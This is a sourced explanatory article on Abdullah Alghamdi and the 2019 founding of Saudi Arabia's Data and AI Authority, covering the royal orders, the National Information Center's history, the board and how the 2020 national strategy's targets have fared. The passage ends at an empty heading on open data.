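# Abdullah Alghamdi and the founding of Saudi Arabia's Data and AI Authority (SDAIA)

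## Alghamdi's career and the state's data systems before August 2019

Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, a Saudi software engineer and former university professor, has been president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) since October 2019. SDAIA is the government body that sets the kingdom's data and AI policy, runs much of the state's data infrastructure and regulates the use of data. King Salman founded it by royal order on 30 August 2019. He placed under it the National Information Center (NIC), the security services' computing centre, which had run government computer systems for forty years, and on the same day he made Alghamdi the centre's director. As an academic, Alghamdi had worked on software and military command systems. Most public information on the centre and on Alghamdi comes from the Saudi state, or from newspapers and websites that repeat its announcements, and the accounts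 disagree in places.

### Orders, ranks and offices

A royal order is a decision that the king issues in his own name, with a number that begins with A. Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019), a translated collection on a Saudi news site, contains thirteen royal orders from the day of SDAIA's founding. In each, the king lists the laws and earlier decisions he has reviewed, then gives numbered instructions. He used the thirteen orders to create a ministry, rename another, turn Riyadh's development authority into a royal commission, and appoint or remove eleven officials. Royal decrees, whose numbers begin with M, are a separate instrument that the king uses to enact laws after the cabinet has dealt with them. For example, a June 2020 decree in the central bank's rulebook (SAMA, 2020) cites two cabinet resolutions. English translations and newspapers often call both instruments "royal decrees".

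The new heads of the human rights and anti-corruption commissions, appointed that day, received the "rank of minister", which gives its holder a minister's standing without a ministry. Alghamdi, as director of the NIC, received the "excellent rank". A deputy minister appointed in the same batch received a rank translated as the "prestigious rank". This is probably the same Arabic term, which would make Alghamdi equal in rank to a deputy minister.

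SDAIA's founding order refers to the prime minister and deputy prime minister by title only. King Salman was his own prime minister, as MEED's *King Salman overhauls Saudi security apparatus* noted of the arrangements in 2017. His son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, was deputy prime minister and minister of defence, and Al Arabiya's *Saudi King Salman reshapes country's political and security affairs council* (2018) gives him both titles in December 2018. In 2019, therefore, a body "linked to the prime minister" answered to the king, and a board under the deputy prime minister was chaired by the crown prince.

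Vision 2030, which the government launched in 2016, is a programme of economic and social reform meant to reduce the kingdom's dependence on oil. Saudi officials cite it in connection with a wide range of decisions. When the king reorganised the domestic security services in July 2017, Arab News reported that the minister of culture and information, Awwad Al-Awwad, said the orders complied with "the vision". Asharq Al-Awsat linked another order issued that day, on developing the historical site of AlUla, to the programme's aims. A reference to Vision 2030 in an official text is therefore weak evidence that the programme caused the decision.

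### The National Information Center, 1979 to 2019

The NIC began in 1979 as the Computer Center, set up to build an information system for the Interior Ministry. A year later it became the General Administration of Central Information, and in 1982 the Supreme Committee for Administrative Reform gave it its present name. This chronology comes from the state news agency, in Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia's NIC obtains star certification in cloud computing* (2019). The Interior Ministry ran the police, traffic and passport departments, so the centre's systems supported services that most citizens and foreign residents have to use. The centre also did computing work for other government agencies through branches around the country. Saudipedia's *National Information Center* (2021) lists Absher, the online portal for Interior Ministry services, among the centre's platforms and describes an institute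 that trains civil servants in information technology.

In July 2017 King Salman moved the National Information Center from the Interior Ministry to a new agency, the Presidency of State Security, which took over counterterrorism and domestic intelligence and reported to him as prime minister. A month earlier he had removed his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef, the crown prince and long-time interior minister, and made Mohammed bin Salman heir. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia forms new apparatus of state security* (2017) lists the centre among the bodies transferred, along with the General Directorate of Investigation (the domestic intelligence service, known as the Mabahith), two special forces, the security aviation command and the technical affairs directorate.

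The transfer is one of the better documented facts in the centre's history. MEED, a trade publication on Middle Eastern business, reported it from the published orders, and Noon Post's *القرارات الملكية السعودية* (2017) quoted the state news agency's Arabic text, which mentions the centre by name. On the purpose of the change, the Saudi press stressed efficiency and freeing the Interior Ministry for everyday services, while MEED wrote that the orders consolidated the king's control over the security services. The New Arab's *Saudi national security overhaul grants monarch sweeping new powers* reported that the king and the crown prince would handle the new agency directly. That November, a counterterrorism law moved more powers from the Interior Ministry to State Security and the public prosecutor. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia New Counterterrorism Law Enables Abuse* (2017) objected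 that the law also criminalised peaceful acts unrelated to terrorism.

King Salman's order founding SDAIA cites two earlier decisions that bear on the NIC. One is Royal Order A/293 of 20 July 2017 (26/10/1438 in the Islamic calendar). The king issued a batch of orders that day, on subjects including falconry and the stock market regulator, and in the press reports only the one on State Security affects the NIC. A/293 is almost certainly that order, although the match rests on date and subject rather than a printed number. This would explain why the founding order cites A/293, since the king was undoing part of that earlier decision.

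The other is Cabinet Resolution 495 of May 2018, "on the National Information Center". Its effect is harder to establish because the 2019 orders cite it without giving its terms. When the king appointed new heads of the human rights and anti-corruption commissions in August 2019, the preambles listed the cabinet resolutions that set out how each commission was to work. The order making Alghamdi director of the NIC cites Resolution 495 in the same place, so the cabinet may well have used it to give the centre its own charter, or at least rules for the director's post. This is an inference from drafting habits, and it does not settle whether the centre also left State Security in 2018.

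The National Information Center (NIC) probably remained under State Security until SDAIA was founded. On 20 June 2019, a year after the resolution and ten weeks before SDAIA existed, the state news agency still described the centre as belonging to "the State Security Presidency". The agency was reporting that BSI, the British standards body, had certified the NIC's cloud computing services, and it presented the centre as the first Saudi government body to obtain such a certificate. Eye of Riyadh's directory entry, *The National Information Center NIC*, lists the same sequence of owners: the Interior Ministry, State Security from 2017, and SDAIA from 31 August 2019.

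Other accounts leave out State Security. According to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025), the centre belonged to the Interior Ministry from 1979 until it joined SDAIA, and Saudipedia's *Ministry of Interior* still lists it among that ministry's sectors. Saudipedia, an online encyclopedia, names Saudi government bodies as its sources, so its entries carry some official weight, but they are later summaries. The 2017 reports and the news agency's 2019 text were written at the time, so the stronger evidence puts the centre under State Security when the king transferred it.

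The career of Tariq Al-Sheddi, one of its former heads, points to the same close ties. According to the Institute of Public Administration's *His Excellency Dr. Tariq bin Abdullah Al-Sheddi*, he was at different times director-general of the NIC, deputy for planning and development at State Security, adviser to the head of the Mabahith and director of a national security academy. In October 2019 he became president of SDAIA's data management office.

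### Alghamdi at King Saud University

Alghamdi came from outside the security services, though his work had often involved defence. He took a bachelor's degree in information systems at King Saud University in Riyadh in 1991, then a master's degree (1993) and a doctorate (1997) at the University of Sheffield in England, according to Arab News' *Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi* (2019). Arab News gives the subject of the doctorate as software engineering, while *HE Prof Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*, a speaker biography from the technology analyst firm Constellation Research, gives it as computer science. Arab News dates his postdoctoral study at the University of Ottawa to 2004, and Constellation Research dates it to 2005.

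Alghamdi worked as a programmer for a private company and developed and managed databases for the Ministry of Defense and the Saudi Telecom Company, according to Saudipedia's *Abdullah Sharaf al-Ghamdi* (2025). He also consulted for the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems on C4I (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence), the systems a military headquarters uses to gather information and direct its forces.

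Sources conflict on when Alghamdi worked for BAE. The Arab News profile says he consulted for the company until 2010, "before he went into teaching", and was a professor from 2010 to 2014. But the same profile says he rose from teaching assistant through assistant professor, and Saudipedia and Constellation Research both date his full professorship to 2011. He could not have risen through those ranks in a year. Saudipedia also places his consulting for British Aerospace in 2011, alongside a visiting professorship at George Mason University in Virginia. Most likely, he consulted while holding a university post, and Arab News presented the overlapping jobs as consecutive.

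Alghamdi founded and chaired the software engineering department at King Saud University. Saudipedia and Constellation Research both describe it as the first in the kingdom, but neither gives a founding date. The department taught men and women, and its degree programme won accreditation twice. Alghamdi led the accreditation work, taught software architecture and object-oriented development (building programs from self-contained units of data and code), and supervised master's and doctoral theses. Arab News still described him as the department's chairman in October 2019.

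Several profiles describe him as the first Saudi professor of software engineering. Saudipedia ties this claim to his full professorship in 2011, and Arab News repeated it in October 2019. Two months earlier, when he was appointed to the NIC, Arab News had said only that he was the first Saudi "to pursue" such a professorship. Constellation Research says he became a full professor in 2011 but doesn't say he was the first. The claim is plausible because he also founded what his profiles call the country's first software engineering department, but those profiles are the only evidence for it.

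In 2010 Alghamdi set up a research centre for command and control systems, the part of his university career closest to his later job. According to Saudipedia, the centre carried out studies and consulting for military, industrial and civil clients, and worked on bringing foreign technology into the kingdom and adapting it. Its fields came to include data science, AI, cybersecurity and robotics. It was later renamed Thakaa, Arabic for "intelligence", and moved to Monshaat, the government authority for small and medium-sized businesses. Constellation Research lists the command centre and Thakaa as two separate institutions that he founded and directed. It also describes the command centre as the second specialised centre of its kind in the world, without naming the other. Saudipedia gives the more specific account, in which the two are a single centre that changed its name.

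Alongside this work, Alghamdi became an intermediary between the university and the armed forces. He chaired a joint committee of the Ministry of Defense and King Saud University on technology transfer in command and control, and the committees behind two international conferences and a national symposium on C4I. He also became the university's assistant vice rector for knowledge exchange and technology transfer. He supervised research centres in fields far from his own, including renewable energy, biotechnology and engineering materials, as well as the Center of Excellence in Information Assurance, which was much closer to his field and dealt with protecting information systems. By the time he reached the NIC, he had spent years managing institutions as well as writing software.

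### The Royal Court, the federation and the proposal for SDAIA

Alghamdi also worked for the Royal Court, the king's office. Saudipedia lists two posts there, both connected with the Center for Communication and Knowledge Foresight: chairman of the board of its Secure Communications Center and assistant general supervisor for digital transactions. The entry does not give dates or duties, but the titles suggest that he was responsible for protected communications and for moving official business from paper to computers.

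He was also deputy chairman and then chairman of the Saudi Federation for Cybersecurity, Programming and Drones. Constellation Research credits him with leading its founding. Neither source gives dates for his time there or describes the federation's programmes, so it is hard to judge how his work there affected his rise.

According to Saudipedia, Alghamdi led the team that drafted the proposal for SDAIA. If so, he designed the institution before the king put him in charge of it that October, which would make his appointment look like the natural next step. Constellation Research credits him more broadly with leading "the establishment of SDAIA" and the development of the NIC's strategy. Saudipedia also describes him as head of the centre's strategy team, but doesn't indicate whether he held that role before he became its director. If he did, that would help explain how a professor came to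 draft a plan for the state's data.

Neither account independently confirms the claim. Saudipedia lists SDAIA among the sources for its entry, so the claim may come from the organisation Alghamdi runs. The Constellation Research text is a speaker's biography that calls him "His Excellency" throughout and reads as if his own office supplied it. The Arab News profile of October 2019, published when he became president, covers his degrees, his consulting and his department but does not mention a proposal, though the omission proves little in so short an article.

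In the founding order of 30 August 2019, King Salman gave the cabinet's committee of experts ninety days to prepare SDAIA's organisation "in coordination with the National Information Center", which Alghamdi began directing that day. He therefore had an official part in shaping the authority from that date. The order does not show who had proposed the idea to the king, or in what form.

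## The royal orders of 2019 and who the authority answers to

King Salman founded SDAIA with Royal Order A/471 of 30 August 2019, a text of five short clauses. In the first, he established the authority, linked it "directly" to the prime minister and gave it a board of directors. The deputy prime minister would chair the board and the prime minister would appoint its members. In the second clause, the king created two bodies under SDAIA, the National Center for AI (NCAI) and the National Data Management Office (NDMO). In Amlak's translation, the order contains no definition of data or AI, no list of powers, no budget and no mention of a president.

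Under the third clause, the NIC became part of SDAIA but kept "all its powers, tasks and responsibilities" until the government completed the legal procedures for the authority and the two new bodies. SDAIA had no statute yet, so the clause preserved the legal basis for the centre's police and passport systems. It also made the centre's existing powers provisional, since the government could redistribute them once the new bodies had their own rules.

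The fourth clause gave the cabinet's committee of experts ninety days, until 28 November, to draft the organisational arrangements. In orders issued the same day as SDAIA's, the king told the experts to consult "the relevant authorities" on the new industry ministry, the Riyadh commission and the audit bureau. For SDAIA he named only the NIC, so the communications ministry had no stated part in drafting the new body's rules, although their work would overlap. The fifth clause was a routine instruction to carry out the order.

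### The board

On the same day, King Salman named eight board members by office in a separate order, No. 74167. Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019), a news report with the same list as Amlak's, calls the order a "supreme decree". The order's number has no letter A, which is consistent with the king issuing it as prime minister under the first clause of A/471.

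Four of the eight board members other than the chairman held security posts: the minister of interior, the national security adviser, the head of general intelligence and the head of State Security. The other four were the ministers of commerce and investment, finance, communications and information technology, and economy and planning. The chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, was also minister of defence, so five of the nine board members had a security or defence job.

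The board of the Riyadh commission, which the king set up the same day with the same chairman, differed from SDAIA's. It was larger, made up of ministers, local officials and company chairmen, and included only one of the four security officials, the interior minister. SDAIA's board most likely reflects its takeover of the NIC, which had previously belonged to the Interior Ministry and State Security. The heads of both now sat on SDAIA's board.

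All eight members were government officials. That December, by contrast, the cabinet added three people to the Saudi Space Commission's board for their expertise, according to Alkhafji News, a Saudi news site. Order 74167 shows only SDAIA's founding board. By October 2020 investment had its own ministry, so one of the eight seats no longer matched a single minister.

### Appointments from 2019 to 2026

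Alghamdi's time as director of the NIC, which began with Royal Order A/482, lasted less than eight weeks. On 23 October the king made him president of SDAIA with the rank of minister, in a set of orders that also appointed new foreign and transport ministers. Saudi Gazette's *Faisal Bin Farhan new foreign minister; Saleh Al-Jasser minister of transport* (2019) lists three more appointments at the authority. Saleh Al-Othaim became Alghamdi's deputy, Assam Al-Waqit took over the NIC, and Tariq Al-Sheddi, a former head of the NIC, became president of the NDMO. The article does not name a head for the NCAI.

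During the experts' remaining five weeks, Al-Waqit directed the centre they were consulting, but the centre now came under Alghamdi's authority. Alghamdi was therefore well placed to influence the statute throughout, first as head of the NIC and then as president of SDAIA. These dated orders are better evidence that he helped design the authority than the claim that he led the team behind the original proposal. They don't show what he asked for, or whether the experts agreed.

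On 15 May 2024, Sami bin Abdullah Muqeem became vice president of SDAIA and Al-Rabdi bin Fahd Al-Rabdi became head of the NDMO, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia issues royal decrees* (2024). The newspaper gave no reason for the changes and did not mention Al-Othaim or Al-Sheddi, so others may have held the two posts in between.

Alghamdi was still SDAIA's president in 2026, when the Saudi daily Okaz quoted him after the cabinet approved the charter of an AI research and ethics centre in Riyadh under UNESCO's auspices. The evidence for the other posts is older. Muqeem and Al-Rabdi are the most recent known holders of their posts. Al-Waqit was appointed to run the NIC in 2019, but that does not confirm he still does. The current head of the NCAI is also unconfirmed.

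### The statute of December 2019

In December 2019 the cabinet approved SDAIA's "organisational arrangements", the closest thing the authority has to a statute. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, identifies the text as Cabinet Resolution 292 of 24 December (27/4/1441 in the Islamic calendar). Alkhafji News reported the cabinet session without a date, but ministers discussed the newly announced 2020 budget and congratulated Algeria's president on his election, which puts the session in the second half of December.

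The Council of Economic and Development Affairs, a committee of ministers chaired by Mohammed bin Salman, recommended the arrangements to the cabinet in a document dated 5 December, a week after the ninety days ran out. For tax amendments and several foreign agreements on the same agenda, the cabinet considered a decision of the Shura Council, the kingdom's appointed advisory assembly, and then prepared a royal decree. Alkhafji News mentions neither step for SDAIA. The authority therefore seems to rest on a royal order and a cabinet resolution, not on a law, and the cabinet could presumably change the resolution without going to the Shura Council.

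According to Gowling WLG, the resolution made SDAIA the main authority for data and AI, covering regulation, development, oversight and coordination across sectors. SDAIA's own summary, which appears in English in Tomorrow.City's *SDAIA national reference in the field of data and AI*, describes it as the "competent authority" for data and AI, the "national reference" on their "organization, development, and handling", and the holder of "original competence" in operation, research and innovation. The Arabic word translated as "organization", which SDAIA uses in its framework of professional standards, also means regulation, so the phrase covers making rules. "Original competence" is a legal term for primary jurisdiction.

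The same authority can therefore run the state's data systems, do research on them and write the rules that govern them. The advantage is that the people who write the standards have colleagues who must put them into practice. The drawback is that when the NDMO checks whether the NIC follows the data rules, both offices answer to the same president.

Okaz reported in 2025 that SDAIA has legal personality, which normally means a body can own property and sign contracts in its own name. None of these accounts covers how the state funds the authority, who approves its budget, or whether the cabinet has amended the arrangements. Gowling WLG, writing about a framework that SDAIA published in 2026, cites Resolution 292 as its legal basis and notes no amendment. This suggests the resolution is still in force, but a law firm's short summary could easily omit a later change.

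### Two lines to one man

SDAIA was "directly linked" to the prime minister, so it had no ministry above it. In 2019 the prime minister was King Salman. Alghamdi ran the authority under a board whose members the king had chosen and which the king's son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, chaired. SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) opens with a page for the king, as prime minister, followed by one for Mohammed bin Salman, as crown prince, deputy prime minister, minister of defence and "Chairman of SDAIA".

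In September 2022 King Salman made Mohammed bin Salman prime minister. When the cabinet declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", Alghamdi thanked the king and the crown prince. Okaz identified the crown prince as prime minister and chairman of SDAIA's board, so both of SDAIA's reporting lines now lead to him. The king still has a formal role because he appoints senior officials by royal order. Arab News included the 2024 appointments at SDAIA in a list of royal decrees.

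The wording of A/471 no longer fits this arrangement. The king's order gave the chair to the deputy prime minister without naming anyone, so a new deputy would have been entitled to it in 2022. For Mohammed bin Salman to keep it, the king or the cabinet must have changed the rule or made an exception. His titles in the press show that he kept the chair, but not which decision allowed it.

The change removed a formal check. Until 2022 one man chaired the board and another appointed its members, but under the 2019 wording the prime minister would now do both. The practical difference may be small, because the crown prince already chaired the council that sent SDAIA's statute to the cabinet.

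It is harder to judge how closely Mohammed bin Salman supervises the authority. Okaz reported that the board adopted rules on the "secondary use" of data, meaning its use for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. But the chairmanship alone is weak evidence of day-to-day control, because he chairs many such bodies. At the session that approved SDAIA's arrangements, the cabinet also made the deputy prime minister chairman of King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, the state research agency.

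### The three bodies under SDAIA

The NDMO makes the rules. According to the 2020 strategy, it "manages national data as a digital asset", writes standards and regulations, and makes sure others comply. According to Saudipedia's *National Data Management Office (NDMO)* (2021), the office also sets controls on AI, and its policies apply to data in any form, including paper files, emails, meetings, maps and handwritten notes. Its stated aims include getting government bodies to share data, protecting personal data, and keeping what the entry calls "digital national sovereignty" over it.

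The NCAI has the least defined job of the three. The 2020 strategy assigned it to set up a centre of excellence for AI research with companies and universities. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a briefing from the international advisory firm DGA Group, describes the NCAI's role as AI research, innovation and deployment.

The NIC operates the infrastructure, but the extent of its mandate was unclear from the start. In the 2020 strategy, SDAIA described the centre as "the national data bank, hosting all government data", and as the government's main source of AI-based analysis. But the communications ministry's Cloud First Policy, issued a year earlier, required government bodies to use the NIC's government cloud only for data in the two most sensitive classes. They could store the rest with other providers, including private companies. Albright Stonebridge Group's *Saudi Arabia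 Unveils National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence (NSDAI)* (2020) pointed out the contradiction a week after the strategy's launch. It advised cloud companies to watch for clarification, since they would be shut out of a large market if the NIC hosted all government data.

Later descriptions favour the broad reading but do not settle the matter. In 2025 Saudipedia called the NIC "the sole entity possessing rights to store government data". The same entry says the NIC's government cloud, Deem, serves forty government entities, but it is unclear how much of the state that covers. The two texts can also be reconciled. SDAIA's National Data Bank programme brings together more than 150 government data sets, so "hosting all government data" may have meant holding copies for analysis while ministries kept their working systems elsewhere. A cloud company could not safely rely on that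 reading.

The 2019 structure has otherwise lasted. Saudipedia in 2025 and DGA Group in July 2026 both list the same three bodies under SDAIA, with much the same division of work. Saudipedia's entry on SDAIA says the authority adopted the data policies of September 2020, while its entry on the NDMO attributes several of them to that office.

### Overlap with other parts of the government

In October 2020, Albright Stonebridge Group found several unclear boundaries between SDAIA and other government bodies. The communications ministry already made digital policy, and its regulator, the Communications and Information Technology Commission, oversaw many digital companies. The investment ministry was responsible for attracting foreign capital, which SDAIA now also promised to do in its strategy. The consultancy expected overlaps and gaps in authority to cause confusion for several months.

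The NDMO's first regulations partly answered the question by making the office the regulator for organisations that had none, so companies under the communications commission stayed there. Albright Stonebridge Group thought the office's enforcement role might grow. SDAIA's role in personal data did grow, and it now enforces the kingdom's general privacy law across the private sector. The minister of communications had a seat on SDAIA's founding board, where he could raise conflicts directly, though the commission itself had no seat.

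In 2021 the government created the Digital Government Authority, which absorbed the older e-government programme, Yesser. According to DGA Group, which is unrelated to the authority, the new body sets standards for digital public services and measures how well agencies meet them. It is also responsible for connecting government systems, cloud operations, digital procurement and strategies for emerging technology. Its cloud work comes close to the NIC's, and any strategy for emerging technology will include AI. DGA Group treats the two authorities as complementary, with SDAIA in charge of data and AI and the Digital Government Authority in charge of digital services. A third body, the National Cybersecurity Authority, sets security controls for both fields.

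All three sets of rules apply to a ministry that wants to use AI in a public service. In the summer of 2026, SDAIA was consulting on a draft policy to make AI the default consideration in government services. The cybersecurity authority was consulting on how to secure AI systems, and the Digital Government Authority on controls that would require every agency to appoint a chief enterprise architect, an official who keeps its technology projects in line with national standards. The three consultations were due to close on 28 July, 5 August and 14 August.

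## The 2020 national strategy and how its targets have fared

SDAIA spent its first year preparing the National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI), a plan with targets for 2030. When the authority unveiled its branding in March 2020, Alghamdi promised an ambitious strategy that would use national resources better, improve efficiency and help create new industries. Malin reports in *Saudi National Strategy for Data and AI Approved* that SDAIA had still published no details when the king approved the plan that summer.

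Alghamdi made the approval public in remarks quoted by the state news agency on 9 August. The Saudi financial news site Argaam summarised the agency's report in *King Salman approves policy on data, artificial intelligence* (2020). Neither Argaam nor Malin gives an order number or a date for the king's decision.

### The claim about 66 goals

In the same statement, Alghamdi said the strategy would help achieve 66 of the kingdom's goals that relate "directly or indirectly" to data and AI. That is more than two-thirds of the 96 strategic objectives in Vision 2030. But SDAIA did not list the 66 goals or mention the number in the strategy it published that October. Almost any goal could also count as "indirectly" related. Reducing road deaths, for example, would count if the traffic police used accident data to decide where to put cameras.

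The 66 goals in Alghamdi's claim were ones the government had already set, and other agencies were mostly responsible for them. Some writers mistook them for SDAIA's own programme of work. Stone (2020), in *Saudi Arabia’s king approves national artificial intelligence strategy*, wrote that the authority would "work towards 66 goals", and Saudipedia's *National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI)* counts them among the strategy's objectives.

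Global Government Forum's *Saudi Arabia signs off on Artificial Intelligence policy* (2020) reported that the strategy should add SAR 500 billion ($133 billion) to GDP by 2030. That figure probably came from a 2017 study by the consultancy PwC, from which Malin cites an almost identical $135 billion. PwC was estimating the effect of AI in general on the Saudi economy, two years before SDAIA existed, so its study could not measure the strategy's effect.

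### The Global AI Summit

SDAIA had planned to hold its first Global AI Summit in March 2020 but postponed it because of the pandemic. By August it had settled on 14 and 15 September, but the event took place online on 21 and 22 October. SDAIA organised it with the Saudi secretariat of the G20, which the kingdom chaired that year, and the crown prince was its patron, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Outlines Strategy to Become Global Leader in AI by 2030*.

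Alghamdi launched the strategy on the first day of the summit. He said that countries were competing fiercely to lead in AI and that the debate about its dangers had been "overly negative", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s $20bn bid to lead the world in artificial intelligence* (2020). Saudi Arabia and the World Bank also announced an initiative to help poorer countries, especially in Africa, develop AI. Esam Al-Wagait (spelled Assam Al-Waqit by Saudi Gazette in 2019), the director of the NIC, presented the initiative with Makhtar Diop, a World Bank vice president.

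Alghamdi described the summit as an annual event. In 2021 a SDAIA consultant still hoped to hold the second one that year, according to Arab News' *SDAIA aims to put Saudi in global top 10*, but it did not take place until September 2022.

### What the document contains

SDAIA divided its ambitions into three stages. Until 2025 it would apply data and AI to the most urgent needs of Vision 2030. By 2030 the country would build competitive strengths in a few specialised fields, and after 2030 it would become a leading exporter of data and AI products. The strategy covers only the first two stages, and SDAIA expected to write a new strategy for the third.

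The plan has six "dimensions", which SDAIA split into fifteen tracks of work:

- **Ambition** (one track): international events and partnerships.
- **Skills** (three): basic training for workers and students, a supply of specialists, and a smaller group of experts.
- **Policy and regulation** (three): rules for data and AI, incentives for companies, and easier immigration for skilled foreigners.
- **Investment** (two): dedicated funds, and a service to help investors.
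- **Research and innovation** (two): stronger university research, and test sites in new cities such as NEOM.
- **Ecosystem** (four): plans for individual sectors, shared technology platforms, smart cities, and data officers in government bodies.

It also named five priority sectors: education, government, healthcare, energy and transport.

The roadmap at the end of the document does not match these stages. SDAIA set aside 2020 for writing the strategy, 2021 for testing the first projects, 2022 and 2023 for adding more, and 2024 and 2025 for carrying them out nationwide. The roadmap stops there, although the targets run to 2030, so no phase covers the years in which the country was supposed to develop its specialised strengths. SDAIA did not name the fields for these strengths. In its launch press release, carried by the Italian news agency ANSA (2020), it promised only "specialisms in specific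 areas of AI" between 2025 and 2030.

### The targets

The English and Arabic texts of SDAIA's strategy list the same nine targets for 2030. Neither includes the most widely reported target, a place among the world's top fifteen countries in AI. Alghamdi announced that target at the launch, according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia rolls out national strategy for data, artificial intelligence* (2020), and Saudipedia still includes it. A year after the launch, Arab News reported in a headline that SDAIA was aiming for the top ten in "data and AI". SDAIA may have raised its target, or the newspaper may have merged the AI target with the top-ten target for open data.

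| Target for 2030 | Latest figure | Does it match the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 in AI (announced by Alghamdi, not in the document) | 14th in 2024 (Tortoise Media) | Yes on this index, but SDAIA named none |
| About 40% of the workforce trained in basic data and AI skills | 45.2% of internet users used AI tools in 2025 (communications regulator) | No, this measures use |
| About 15,000 local specialists in the workforce | Unconfirmed | – |
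| About 5,000 experts | Unconfirmed | – |
| Top 10 in open data | 1st in 2024 (United Nations); 41st of 197 in 2024 (Open Data Watch) | Depends on the index |
| "High maturity" of legislation | No scale set | – |
| SAR 30 billion in foreign investment | Unconfirmed | – |
| SAR 45 billion in local investment | Unconfirmed | – |
| Top 20 in peer-reviewed publications on data and AI | Unconfirmed | – |
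| About 300 start-ups | 664 companies (unofficial website, undated) | No, these may not be start-ups |

Newspapers combined some of these targets, so the 20,000 people in most launch reports are the 15,000 specialists plus the 5,000 experts. SDAIA defined specialists as graduates in the field and experts as people who work on innovation. In the document, the 15,000 are specialists "in workforce", but Arab News and Sharma, in *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*, both wrote of 20,000 people to be trained. The difference matters for judging results because someone who finishes a course may never work in the field, while a Saudi engineer who studied abroad counts as a specialist even if SDAIA had no part in the training.

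The SAR 75 billion investment figure (about $20 billion) combines the foreign and local targets. SDAIA counted the Saudi government's own spending towards it, so the state could reach the local target of SAR 45 billion without attracting private investors. Money that the sovereign wealth fund puts into Humain, its AI company, would presumably count.

The target for legislation is the vaguest. SDAIA promised "high maturity" in the English version but only "major progress", which is easier to achieve, in the Arabic. Saudi Arabia has since put a general privacy law into force, which is progress, but neither version gives a scale or threshold for judging whether the target has been met.

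### Rankings in AI, open data and research

Alghamdi did not say which index he meant by the top fifteen in AI. The British news company Tortoise Media ranked Saudi Arabia 14th in its 2024 Global AI Index, just inside the target. The index combines scores for areas such as skilled staff, computing infrastructure, research and government strategy. In 2023 Tortoise had ranked the kingdom first for government strategy but well outside the top fifteen overall, so an index that gives more weight to planning will favour the kingdom. Saudi Arabia's position in 2025 and 2026 is unconfirmed.

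Whether Saudi Arabia has met its target for open data (government data published for anyone to reuse) depends on the index used. The strategy aims for a top-ten place by 2030 in an "Open data index" but does not name the publisher. Saudi Arabia came first in the UN's Open Government Data Index for 2024, according to the regional business site TRENDS MENA. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Ranks 4th Globally in Digital Services* adds that the kingdom scored 100% for the availability of open government data in that year's UN survey. By this measure, SDAIA reached its target six years early. But Saudi Arabia ranked 41st of 197 countries in the 2024 Open Data Inventory.

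The two indexes measure different things. Open Data Watch, the non-profit that compiles the inventory, assesses how many subjects a country's official statistics cover, how detailed they are and how easily people can download and reuse them. The UN index also counts written policies and a central portal, both of which SDAIA has produced. The UN result is good evidence that Saudi Arabia has set up a system for publishing data, but the inventory is the better guide to how useful its official statistics are to a researcher.

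In November 2026 the UN ranked Saudi Arabia first in the world for online government services and among the top five in its overall e-government index, according to the business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية الأولى عالميا في الخدمات الحكومية الرقمية* (2026). The newspaper noted that the kingdom had beaten a Vision 2030 target for e-government four years early. SDAIA's target for open data is separate, and the 2024 ranking is the latest confirmed result for it.

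SDAIA also did not fully define its research target. It wanted Saudi Arabia to rank in the top twenty countries for peer-reviewed publications on data and AI, but it named no database and did not say whether to count papers or citations. A simple count of papers would favour countries with many researchers and ignore research quality, which SDAIA also wanted to improve under the strategy. The kingdom's current rank is unconfirmed.

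### Training and specialists

The 40% training target has an unclear denominator. SDAIA used "total workforce" in its list of targets but "the national workforce and students" in its description of the matching track. Most workers in Saudi Arabia are foreigners, so the number of people to train differs by several million between the two definitions.

The closest recent figure comes from the communications regulator, which found that 45.2% of internet users in the kingdom used AI tools in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026) reports that 55.7% of people in their twenties used the tools, compared with 53.4% of those aged 10 to 19 and 14.8% of those aged 60 to 74. The survey includes schoolchildren, and people can use the tools without any training. Still, the results suggest that demand for basic AI skills has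 grown far faster than SDAIA could have expected in 2020, before chatbots became popular.

SDAIA was still starting new education programmes in November 2026, when it began a "Year of Artificial Intelligence" initiative in universities, as Hassan (2026) reported in *SDAIA launches Year of Artificial Intelligence initiative in universities*. Students who take part will not count towards the 15,000 target until they graduate and find work in the field. To check progress, SDAIA would need employment data, such as the number of Saudis in data and AI jobs, not attendance figures.

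### Investment and start-ups

The only available total for investment comes from a weak source. Saudi Vision 2030's *SDAIA (Saudi Data and AI Authority)*, an entry on an unofficial website that carries advertising, credits the authority with "driving" $9.1 billion in AI investments and 664 companies. The sum is about SAR 34 billion, or 45% of the target. It isn't enough to judge whether the country is on course, because the entry's summary does not give a period, separate foreign from local money, or say whether investors have spent the money or only promised it.

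Officials have announced much larger plans. In September 2026 the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, told an audience in Silicon Valley about the kingdom's efforts to attract AI companies. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) reported plans for more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity that data centres draw. By industry estimates, one gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars, including the chips, so a small part of the plan could cost more than SDAIA's $20 billion target. The 14 gigawatts are still only planned, however, and the money will not count as investment until it is spent.

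The 664 companies are more than twice the target of 300 start-ups, but they may include established firms and the local offices of foreign ones. Sources also describe the target differently. SDAIA wrote "~300" in the document, Argaam reported that Alghamdi wanted "more than 300", and Arab News wrote of 300 "active" start-ups. A target of active start-ups is harder to reach because companies that close no longer count.

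### Open data after 2025

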